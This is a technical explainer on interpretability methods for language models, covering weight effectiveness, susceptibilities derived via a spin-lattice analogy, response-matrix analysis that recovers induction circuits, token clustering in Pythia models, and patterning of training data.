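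The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given each feature's top examples and the output tokens the feature promotes. Adding the TWERA-ranked connections improved the score to 0.355. The connections were therefore useful, but the result is preliminary because there were only ten groups, and the model often didn't rank the right feature first.

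The Transformer Circuits Thread study of interference in a one-layer transformer used a more direct measure. It defines a weight's effectiveness as roughly how far the model's predictions move when researchers remove the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(Δ)]

Here Δ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001, its effectiveness on that text is ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.002. A weight that adds only 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, about 50 times as much. A large weight from "IN" to "utions" therefore does little harm, because that continuation is almost never plausible. Ranking by effectiveness moved that weight far down the list and put sensible endings in capitals at the top.

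The researchers also measured each weight's helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove it, because effectiveness doesn't measure whether a weight improves the predictions. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample, 48% of weights had positive helpfulness. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that changing the units would do more to make the whole model readable than improving how the weights are ranked.

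## What a susceptibility measures

A susceptibility measures how a component's weights respond to a shift in the training data, whereas patching, edge scores and attribution graphs all track activations. The idea comes from physics, where a susceptibility is the rate at which a property of a material responds to a small outside influence, such as how quickly its magnetisation changes with an applied magnetic field.

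### A lattice divided by a wall

Elliott and Murfet introduce susceptibilities with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each site on a 20-by-20 grid holds a spin s that is either +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement is

H = −Σ s_i s_j, summed over neighbouring pairs

so arrangements in which neighbours agree have low energy. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−βH), where β is the inverse temperature. When β is small (hot), the spins are nearly random. When it is large (cold), nearly all of them align.

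Elliott and Murfet built a wall down the middle of the grid by removing all but one of the spins in a column. The two halves connect through the small gap in the wall and, because the grid wraps around at its edges, by a second, longer route. They picked one probe spin in the left half, drew 20,000 random arrangements at each temperature, and computed the probe's covariance with the total spin of each half. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together.

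Both covariances were small in a hot lattice (β up to about 0.2). For β between 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance with the left half grew while the one with the right half stayed small, and their ratio peaked above 25. Near β = 0.44, where correlations start to extend across the whole lattice, the correlations passed through the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. So one can tell from the covariances which side of the wall the probe is on, but only in a middle range of temperatures.

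These covariances also predict how the system would respond to a small disturbance. Suppose a weak field of strength h acts on the probe spin alone, which adds −h s_probe to the energy. The average total spin of the left half then grows with h at a rate of β times its covariance with the probe. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and it means that a system's response to a disturbance can be predicted from its random fluctuations when undisturbed.

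A second lattice had three regions. Region A was open to both B and C, while a wall separated B from C. With two probes in each region, the covariances formed a table of six rows and three columns. Each probe's largest covariance, between about 25 and 41, was with its own region. Probes in B and C had covariances of about 0 to 1 with each other's region and 11 to 16 with A. Someone could infer from this table alone that B and C interact through A. Researchers compute tables of this kind, called response matrices, for neural networks.

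### From spins to weights

| Spin lattice | Neural network |
|---|---|
| arrangement of spins | setting of the weights, w |
| energy | loss, L(w) |
| field on one spin | small shift in the data distribution |
| total spin of a region | rise in loss when one component's weights move |

A magnet fluctuates by itself, but a trained network has fixed weights. The method therefore imagines a random cloud of weight settings around the trained weights w*. This is the localised posterior, with probabilities proportional to

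exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term makes weights with low loss more probable, and the second makes weights close to w* more probable. In theory, n is the number of data points and β is an inverse temperature, but only their product matters here, so we write t = nβ and call it the posterior's strength. Baker and colleagues used t = 30 and γ = 300 on their small transformer. With these values, raising the loss by 0.1 makes a weight setting about 20 times less probable, and moving it 0.1 away from w* makes it about 4.5 times less probable.

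Without the second term, the posterior could spread over many unrelated solutions. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give this as the reason to localise, since the aim is to study the solution that training found. The theory uses the average loss over the data distribution, which nobody can compute, so in practice researchers use the loss on a sample. Baker and colleagues call the theoretical version of the posterior the annealed posterior, while *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls it the quenched posterior.

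The next ingredient is an observable, a number computed from the weights. Let v be the weights of a component C, such as an attention head, and u all the other weights. Baker and colleagues use

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The delta function δ restricts the calculation to settings where every weight outside C has its trained value. Under this restriction, φ_C is the rise in loss caused by moving the component's weights.

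### The derivative as a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q' another one, such as legal text. A mixture that takes a fraction h of its data from q' has the loss L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on q' minus the loss on q. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the posterior average of an observable after this shift. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/t) × the derivative of ⟨φ⟩_h with respect to h, at h = 0

Measuring this directly would require a new posterior for every shift. A short calculation avoids that:

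1. The shift multiplies the relative probability of each weight setting by e^(−thΔL(w)). For small h, this is about 1 − thΔL(w).
2. The average of φ therefore becomes (⟨φ⟩ − th⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − th⟨ΔL⟩), where all the averages on the right come from the original posterior.
3. To first order in h, this equals ⟨φ⟩ − th(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).
4. The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Taking the derivative and dividing by t gives

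χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Wang, Donoway and Murfet illustrate the same argument with a cloud of weight samples. The shift lowers the probability of samples where ΔL is above average and raises the probability of the others. The average of φ therefore falls if φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, and doesn't change if the two are unrelated.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, also shift the data by reweighting it instead of using a mixture. They give each example x a weight proportional to e^(hψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a property of the example. The covariance, over the data, of ψ with the per-example loss then replaces ΔL.

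### One weight

The smallest possible component has a single weight, w. Suppose all other weights are fixed, the trained value is w = 0, and the loss is aw²/2, where a is its curvature. If we leave out the localising term for now, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(ta), and the average rise in loss is 1/(2t).

Suppose that a data shift makes the loss steeper by adding dw²/2 per unit of h. The variance of w² under this distribution is 2/(ta)², so

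χ = −Cov(aw²/2, dw²/2) = −(ad/4) × 2/(ta)² = −d/(2t²a)

For a = 4, t = 10 and d = 1, this gives −0.00125. We can check this directly by shifting the data by h = 0.1, which raises the curvature to 4.1, narrows the posterior and lowers the average of 2w² from 0.0500 to 0.0488. Dividing the change by h and by t gives −0.00122, and the difference from −0.00125 disappears as h shrinks.

If the shift adds cw instead, the best value of the weight moves to −hc/a and the curvature stays the same. The covariance of w² and w is zero for a symmetric distribution, so χ = 0 however large c is. The average loss rises, but only in proportion to h², so its first derivative at h = 0 is zero. The susceptibility therefore shows whether new data would constrain the weight more tightly or more loosely, but not whether they would change its best value.

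Real losses are not perfectly symmetric. If the loss also contains αw³/6, the curvature differs on the two sides of the minimum, so displacing the minimum changes its curvature. To leading order, the shift cw then gives χ = αc/(2t²a²), which agrees with a general formula that Elliott and Murfet derive for many weights. They conclude that the structured susceptibilities Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence of such cubic terms, because the pure curvature term averages to zero over the data. But that term can differ between data points, so a response matrix could have structure even if the total loss were exactly quadratic.

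The zero for a displacement also assumes that training reached a minimum. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that in practice it only gets close. If the loss still has a slope g at the trained weight, the localising term keeps the posterior from settling at the true minimum, and the shift cw gives

χ = −cgγ/(ta + γ)²

Suppose the curvature is 10 and the leftover slope is only 0.1. With Baker and colleagues' values of t and γ, a displacement with c = 1 then has about six times the effect of a curvature change with d = 1. Estimates from an unfinished training run may therefore mix the two effects.

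### Single tokens and the sign

Researchers usually want to know which tokens a component responds to. They take the shifted data to be a single token y in its context x, with loss ℓ. Its per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

The susceptibility to any larger dataset is the average of these values over its tokens. Baker and colleagues checked this for every attention head and dataset. They had mixed in 10% of each new dataset, so the per-token averages should be 10 times the values measured for whole datasets. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

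A negative susceptibility is interpreted as expression, meaning the component helps predict the token, and a positive one as suppression, meaning the component works against the token. For example, suppose that changing a head's weights from their trained values usually raises the overall loss. If the same changes make a particular token less likely, the trained head was supporting that token, and if they make it more likely, the head was suppressing it.

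The one-weight example shows a complication. Let the token's own loss have curvature b, so that d = b − a, and keep a = 4 and t = 10.

| Curvature of the token's loss | Effect of moving the weight on the token | χ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | hurts it more than average | −0.010 |
| 4 | hurts it as much as average | 0 |
| 0 | none | +0.005 |
| −4 | helps it | +0.010 |

Only the last row shows suppression in the ordinary sense. The value in the third row is positive even though the weight is unrelated to the token, because the definition subtracts the average loss L. Standardising the values by subtracting a component's average over all sampled tokens, as Baker and colleagues do, has the same effect. A positive value can therefore mean that a component suppresses a token or just that it matters less to that token than to most.

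The values depend on context as well as on the token. For one first-layer head, "to" had mostly positive values as an English word and negative ones as part of the LaTeX command for an arrow. In a preliminary check, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these values and neurons that directly raise or lower tokens' logits. Expression and suppression therefore describe how losses vary together, and a head with a negative value for a token does not necessarily write that token to the output.

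Hitchcock and colleagues give some evidence that the sign can track what a component has learned. They trained a transformer with 433,000 parameters to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles in a box, and shifted the data towards states with larger collision forces. The susceptibility of the attention heads, treated as one component, was positive early in training and turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell sharply. Attention is the only part of this model that passes information between particles, so the heads must have been involved in that improvement. The susceptibility of the loss with all weights free to move showed no such change, which suggests that restricting the observable to a component can reveal changes that don't appear in the whole-model value.

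### The local learning coefficient

The average rise in loss has a meaning of its own in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models whose parameters the data do not fully determine. Multiplying it by the posterior's strength gives the estimated local learning coefficient:

λ = t (⟨L⟩ − L(w*))

For the one-weight loss aw²/2, the average rise is 1/(2t), so λ is 1/2 whatever the curvature. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and gives 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0. The coefficient therefore measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, and it can be much smaller than half the number of weights.

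*The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a point if its Fisher information, which measures how steeply the predictions change as the weights move in each direction, is positive in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular there, as nearly all neural networks are. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior assigns higher probability to the simpler one, which has the lower coefficient. To leading order, a difference of 1 in the coefficient makes the simpler solution n times as probable, where n is the number of data points.

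Moving only one component's weights gives a learning coefficient for that component. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of this coefficient as the data shift. This description is loose because their observable uses the original loss even after the shift. If the loss in the observable shifted too, the derivative would be the true rate of change. In the one-weight example, that rate is zero because the shifted loss (a + hd)w²/2 is still quadratic and its learning coefficient is still 1/2. The susceptibility in that example is −d/(2t²a), so a component can have a large susceptibility even though its learning coefficient stays the same.

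### Gradients, ablation and influence functions

Susceptibilities and the activation gradients used in edge attribution patching (EAP) can depend on different properties of the loss. Suppose that a component multiplies its input by a single weight, and that a small change w from the trained weight changes a token's loss by cw + bw²/2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the component's output is then proportional to c, while the susceptibility depends on b and does not depend on c. A component can therefore score zero on one measure and high on the other, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

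Hitchcock and colleagues compared a susceptibility with measures based on loss gradients on a task where they could test the predictions. A transformer learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites always runs from bottom to top. They isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from sites that must be occupied for a path to exist. This part suggested that sparsely occupied grids would teach the rule faster, and retraining on more of these grids confirmed it. The loss and the size of its gradient did not rank the grids this way. The dot product of two gradients gave a similar ranking, but its values were less clearly separated and changed sign twice while the model learned the rule. The observable was the loss of the whole model, so the result supports susceptibilities more as a measure of response to data than as a way to find components.

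Ablation can also disagree with a susceptibility, because it measures the loss with a weight set to zero, which may be far from the trained value. The curvature around the trained value needn't predict the loss there. For two heads on two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between per-token susceptibilities and the rise in each token's loss under zero ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, although noise in either measure would also lower the correlation.

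The closest relative is the influence function, which estimates how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on a test example. In its classical form, for a test loss with gradient g, a training loss with gradient c and a total loss with curvature matrix H, the influence is

−gᵀ H⁻¹ c

This formula fails for a singular model, where H has no inverse. The Bayesian version uses −Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_train) over posterior samples instead, so it needs no inverse. This is a susceptibility whose observable is the loss on the test example. Elliott and Murfet show that when H has an inverse, the two versions agree to leading order, apart from a factor of 1/t.

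A component's observable, by contrast, has zero gradient at the minimum, so its classical influence is zero and only the smaller effect of order 1/t² remains. In the one-weight example, a shift of cw changes the average of a test loss gw at the rate −gc/(ta), after dividing by t, but leaves the component's susceptibility at zero. An influence function can therefore show that a training example changes the model's predictions even when every component's susceptibility to that example is zero.

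### Sampling the weights

Researchers estimate these covariances from samples drawn by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights v* of a component, each step computes

v_new = v − (ε/2) [t ∇L_m(v) + γ(v − v*)] + η

where ε is the step size, L_m the loss on a small batch of data and η random noise with variance ε. The gradient pushes the weights towards low loss, γ pulls them back towards their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. All other weights stay fixed. A second run moves every weight in the network. Baker and colleagues combine the two:

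χ_xy ≈ −⟨φ (ℓ − L)⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C ⟨ℓ − L⟩_all

Here C marks averages over the first run, and "all" marks the average over the second. The second run is needed because the delta function in φ_C restricts the observable but not the posterior.

A component can therefore get a positive value even when its weights have nothing to do with the shift. Suppose the shift affects only some other weight u, whose loss is bu²/2, by adding eu²/2. The first term is zero, but the second is e/(4t²b), because the shift concentrates the posterior around u's trained value, which is where the observable counts. Every component's values thus include a contribution from the network as a whole. Elliott and Murfet describe a later procedure that rescales each component's values and then subtracts each token's average across components, which removes any part the components share equally. The rescaling is necessary anyway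 because the estimator leaves out a factor that differs between components.

The samples are also correlated, because each step starts where the last one ended. In a direction where the loss is flat, successive samples have a correlation of 1 − εγ/2 = 0.85 at Baker and colleagues' settings (ε = 0.001, γ = 300). A hundred consecutive samples therefore estimate the average weight about as well as eight independent ones. Baker and colleagues averaged over four separate runs, or chains, and acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

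Hitchcock and colleagues discarded the first 9,728 of 10,240 steps in each of 12 chains. They accepted a setting only if the loss rose from its starting value and then fluctuated around a stable level, without large spikes or strong correlation between steps, and if all the chains levelled off at the same value. These checks can catch a sampler that has gone wrong, but a healthy sampler can still give different answers for different values of γ and t. Adding the localising term to the one-weight example changes the susceptibility to

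χ = −ad/(2(ta + γ)²)

With t = 30 and d = 1, the values in millionths are:

| Curvature a | γ = 0 | γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −556 | −4.6 |
| 10 | −56 | −13.9 |
| 100 | −5.6 | −4.6 |

Without localisation, the flattest direction responds most, as Elliott and Murfet emphasise. With γ = 300, directions with a curvature of γ/t = 10 respond most, and much flatter directions barely respond. The choice of γ therefore partly determines which parts of a component's behaviour the method can detect, much as the temperature determined whether the wall in the lattice was visible. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of such choices remains poorly understood. Hitchcock and colleagues had to tune the step size, γ and t together, and did not systematically test how much their results depended on these settings.

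### What the estimates cost

Testing another data shift takes little extra compute, because the same weight samples can be reused and only the loss on the new data has to be computed at each one. Observables can share samples too if they are ordinary losses and all weights are free to move. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used this to estimate how 74,508 training examples affect the losses on parts of a benchmark for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Retraining with the examples reweighted based on these estimates raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on comparisons where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and lowered it by 14 points where the better answer was. This was the intended direction, so the estimates contained a usable signal even at this scale, but they gave no information about individual components.

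Component observables can't share samples in this way, since each one needs a run in which only its own weights move. Baker and colleagues estimate the time for one trained network as

m × C × (T + kF)

for m components, C samples per component (on the order of 100), k datasets, a training step that takes time T and a forward pass that takes time F. Their per-token values for four training runs of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters took 16 A100 GPUs 50 hours each. Covering all 384 attention heads cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They expect to reduce this by sampling only some of the heads.

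Separate runs are affordable for heads but not for finer units. At the larger model's rate of about $13 per head, running each of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B separately would cost about $6 million, without accounting for Llama's greater size. EAP avoids this cost by scoring every edge at once.

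## Finding circuits in the response matrix

A single susceptibility describes how one component responds to one change in the data. To find groups of components that work together, Baker and colleagues compute many susceptibilities and arrange them in a response matrix, with datasets or tokens as rows and components as columns. They then look for columns whose values rise and fall together. This method, which they call structural inference, assumes that heads in the same circuit respond similarly to the same patterns.

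### From a table of responses to a group of heads

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the components, such as the attention heads in one layer.
2. Choose the data, either whole datasets or many single tokens in their contexts.
3. Estimate each component's susceptibility to each dataset or token.
4. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that heads with large values don't dominate.
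5. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns that varies most across the rows, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with it, and so on.

PC1, PC2 and PC3 below stand for the first three principal components, which are patterns in the matrix and not parts of the network. Each has a score for every row and a loading for every column. If X is the standardised matrix, then

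X = Σ_k σ_k a_k b_kᵀ

where a_k lists the scores, b_k lists the loadings, and σ_k² is proportional to the share of the variance. Each principal component therefore pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern across the heads.

Here is a small invented example with four heads:

| Token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second half of a repeated pair | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| end of a word | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
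| start of a word | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| space | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The columns already have a mean of zero and equal spread. PC1 has the same loading on every head, separates the top two rows from the bottom two, and accounts for 95% of the variance. PC2 accounts for the other 5%. It has positive loadings on A and B and negative loadings on C and D, with scores of −1 for the repeated pair, 1 for the word ending and 0 for the rest. A researcher would conclude from PC2 that A and B form a group and respond differently from C and D to repeated pairs and word endings.

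A negative susceptibility counts as expression, meaning that the head helps predict the token. PC2 contributes −1 to head A's susceptibility for the repeated pair, but the susceptibility itself is +2, so A expresses the pair only relative to C and D.

The rows limit what the analysis can find. In Baker and colleagues' model, a shift towards ordinary web pages barely separated the heads, perhaps because much of the training text already came from such pages. Individual tokens still had large positive and negative values, but these nearly cancelled out when averaged. Common tokens can also distort the result. One head had unusually negative values on GitHub code, and its stronger response to spaces explained about a third of the gap between it and another head.

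### The induction circuit in a two-layer model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on their 3-million-parameter transformer, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and analysed the two layers separately. To interpret a principal component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fitted each of six patterns. In one of these, the induction pattern, the token completes a pair that appeared earlier in the text, and it rarely follows the pair's first token in general.

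| | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Contrast in the data | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all alike |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against induction patterns | the induction circuit against the rest |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets against a mixture | partly heads that match brackets |

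Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as word segmentation. The model has to learn where words begin and end, and all its heads respond to this similarly.

The main result is that PC2 had positive loadings on exactly the five heads in the model's induction circuit and negative loadings on the other eleven. If all 16 signs were random, this exact split would occur about once in 65,000 tries. An earlier study of the same model had identified the circuit, which consists of two induction heads in the second layer (1:6 and 1:7) and three heads in the first layer that feed them. Two of those three (0:1 and 0:4) attend to the previous token, and one (0:5) attends to the current token.

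The result also held in three more models trained from different random seeds, where the circuit used different heads:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This makes it unlikely that PC2 merely reflects a head's position in the network. But the researchers analysed each layer separately, so the analysis itself did not link the first-layer heads to the second-layer ones. The researchers linked them because PC2 showed the same contrast between word endings and induction patterns in both layers. The matrix does not show that the previous-token heads feed the keys of the induction heads, the connection that makes the circuit work.

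The bracket result is weaker. PC3 had positive loadings on five heads, and earlier ablations had linked three of them to predicting closing brackets. A fourth seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases and in web addresses, which Baker and colleagues suggest could count as a loose kind of bracketing. Scores on other patterns also differed between the layers, so PC3 could have several explanations.

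### The circuit's small share of the variance

PC2 accounts for only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer. After standardisation, it moves a head's value by about 0.06 standard deviations on a typical token, so the method depends on measuring very small differences between heads.

Variance measures how widely the values spread, not how much a head matters to the prediction, so a pattern with a small share of it can still be important. Some of PC1 may also come from the estimator, which adds a contribution from the whole network to every head's values. Excluding PC1, PC2 makes up 39% of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45% in the second. Baker and colleagues also drew ten fresh samples of tokens and found that the loadings hardly changed. This doesn't test for errors in sampling the weights, but such errors would be unlikely to pick out the right heads in all four seeds.

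The bigger difficulty is knowing which small patterns are meaningful. The researchers could recognise the circuit in PC2 because they already had a list of its heads. PC3 has a similar form, but what it represents is much less clear.

The result also depends on how the matrix is prepared. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet report that without standardising each head, PC2 has positive loadings on first-layer heads and negative ones on second-layer heads, and the circuit stands out less clearly. They also note that the original values for induction patterns are positive for every head, so the induction heads express these patterns only relative to the others, as in the invented example.

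### Following the heads through training

Baker and colleagues ran a separate check using susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points in training. The matrix included the heads of both layers, and each row was one dataset at one checkpoint. The first three principal components explained 85.8%, 10.8% and 1.6% of the variance.

PC1 loadings were again similar for all heads. PC2 had strong negative loadings on the six second-layer heads outside the induction circuit, which mainly help predict common word sequences, and a strong positive loading on the previous-token head 0:1. PC3 had strong negative loadings on the two induction heads and a strong positive loading on the current-token head 0:5. As before, the analysis separated the induction heads from the other second-layer heads, but it did not group them with the rest of the circuit. The results therefore support the distinction within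 the second layer more than they support the five-head group.

Susceptibilities to particular patterns also show when a structure forms. The average over all induction patterns starts near zero and grows as the induction heads develop. Wang and Murfet describe the tokens spreading out along PC2 during the same period, mostly because the induction patterns move away from the rest. Researchers can therefore follow a circuit's development without deciding in advance which prompts should elicit it, although they still have to decide which tokens count as induction patterns.

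### Modes of the data

Baker and colleagues explain the structure of the response matrix through modes, which are patterns in the text itself. The modes come from a singular value decomposition of the table of probabilities for every next token after every context. Each mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens.

*Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, works through a small case. Three equally common contexts all end in a full stop:

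| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The decomposition gives two modes. The first weights all three contexts equally and both next tokens equally. The second contrasts context 1 with context 2, and capitalised words with newlines. Context 3 has zero weight in the second mode because it favours neither continuation.

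For a token y in context x, Gordon and colleagues prove that the list of susceptibilities across all components is

χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

Here s_αβ(xy) is the weight of x in context pattern α times the weight of y in token pattern β. It depends only on the text. χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ is the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their values of s are similar, so their susceptibilities should be similar too. But tokens with similar susceptibilities may still follow their contexts for different reasons. For example, if a model has not learned the contrast between capitalised words and newlines, its response to that mode is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in this respect will have nearly the same susceptibilities.

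Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because that would require the true probability of every token in every context. So the theory gives a reason to expect tokens to cluster, but it doesn't provide a way to confirm that a particular cluster corresponds to a mode.

### Clusters of tokens in Pythia

Gordon and colleagues looked for such clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, 780,000 in all, and computed each token's susceptibilities for 32 components. They standardised the columns and then subtracted each row's mean to remove the shared response.

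Next, they linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities, giving closer pairs stronger links. A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to the outside, which its conductance measures:

conductance = weight of links leaving the cluster / total weight of links at its members

If the links at a cluster's members have a total weight of 100, and links with a weight of 15 lead outside the cluster, its conductance is 0.15. The algorithm takes a random walk from a randomly chosen token, with a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the start at each step. It ranks the tokens by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance. It discards clusters that cover nearly everything the walk reached or contain fewer than 20 tokens, then starts again from a token it hasn't yet dealt with.

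This produced 510 clusters, which averaged 976 tokens each and together covered about 64% of the sample. Many grouped tokens by their role in the text rather than by which token they were. An asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used for formatting, while the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

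Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, since none were available for the smaller model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), and most of the matching features were rarely active on other clusters. This is fair evidence that the two methods detect some of the same patterns. But each autoencoder had 32,768 features, which gave every cluster many chances of a match, and a shared pattern could come from the text rather than from similar internal mechanisms.

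A stricter control replaced the localised posterior with random noise around the trained weights that does not depend on how the loss changes in different directions. The same algorithm then found 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens each, but it no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, although noise alone was enough to produce many clusters.

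### Clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues then computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models and checked whether the 510 clusters held together. In every model, up to the one with 1.4 billion parameters, their conductance was well below that of random sets of tokens, which was about 1. Searching each model for new clusters was less successful:

| Parameters | Clusters | Components measured |
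|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

The clusters in the larger models were coherent, but most of them matched patterns already seen in the smallest one. A more capable model should have learned more patterns, so the method is probably missing many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights and that distances between tokens are noisier with more components. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal component analysis alone to find interesting structure in large models.

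Above all, the clusters group inputs and don't show which components pass information to which others, so a cluster is not a circuit. Gordon and colleagues also describe networks of clusters, in which a link between two clusters means that tokens from one tend to appear in the contexts of the other. In web page code, for example, one cluster contains the opening bracket of a tag, others contain the tag's name, and others contain the start of the closing tag. These links describe the order of the text, whereas the edges of a circuit describe paths inside the neural network. Someone who wanted the circuit for closing tags could use these clusters to choose prompts, but would need another method to trace the connections.

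### Changing the data to change the circuit

The results so far are correlations. *Patterning* provides a causal test by running the method in reverse, starting from a desired change inside the model and calculating which change in the training data should produce it. Write dh for a small change in the weight given to each token, and dμ for the resulting change in the components' average observables. With components as the rows of the response matrix χ, and leaving out a constant factor,

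dμ = χ dh

The smallest data change that comes closest to a chosen dμ is then

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that don't have one. If the target is the pattern of heads in one principal component, the answer is the matching pattern in the data, divided by σ. In the invented example, targeting the contrast between heads A and B and heads C and D means shifting weight between repeated pairs and word endings and leaving the other tokens alone.

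Wang and Murfet applied a simplified version of this to the 3-million-parameter model. They scored each training token on PC2 and multiplied the weight of tokens with strongly negative scores, which are mostly induction patterns, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with weaker scores got intermediate weights. They trained four models from scratch for each multiplier and identified induction heads by where the heads attended, without using susceptibilities.

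With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. PC2's share of the variance also fell from 2.96% with normal weights to 0.98% with a weight of 0, though these figures are reported for only one model of each kind.

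This is the best causal evidence so far that PC2 relates to the induction circuit, but it tests PC2's link to the data more directly than its link to the heads. A model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated pairs if training doesn't reward it for doing so, so a simple rule that removed such pairs might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that PC2 identifies the data from which the model learns the circuit, but not that its loadings would identify the right heads in a model whose circuit was unknown.

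Removing induction patterns also changed the model's responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and all three altered settings raised the loss on ordinary text. Computing enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times the compute of training the model once.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Every training example was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Its answers on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not correctly nested, show which algorithm it learned.

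Here each observable was the whole model's loss near one of the two solutions, so the response matrix had two rows. The researchers looked for training examples that affected the two solutions differently. The posterior favours solutions with a lower local learning coefficient, so adding examples that raise one solution's coefficient should make the other solution more common. They trained 100 models on each dataset and measured accuracy on the revealing strings, which is close to 1 for a model that checks nesting and close to 0 for a model that counts.

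| Training data | Mean accuracy on the revealing strings |
|---|---|
| original | 0.310 |
| more strings that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| more strings whose bracket counts differ by two | 0.497 |

The strings with two extra closing brackets worked as predicted. They raised the coefficient of models that check nesting, barely affected those that count, and led all 100 new models to count. The strings whose counts differed by two also moved accuracy in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. They were predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting models, but they lowered the coefficient of every model, especially those that check nesting.

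Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order estimate. They replaced about a third or more of the original examples that should be rejected, which is a lot for a theory of infinitesimal shifts. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can help choose between two known algorithms, but it doesn't locate either algorithm in the network, since neither observable refers to a particular component.

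### Reward models and agents

The largest application of patterning so far has the same limitation, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their reward model's training data using benchmark losses as the observables. Retraining lowered accuracy on some safety questions. They traced the drop to a small class of training examples and confirmed the link with an ablation. Using a finer set of 15 observables then raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on the hardest comparisons and by 1.7 points overall.

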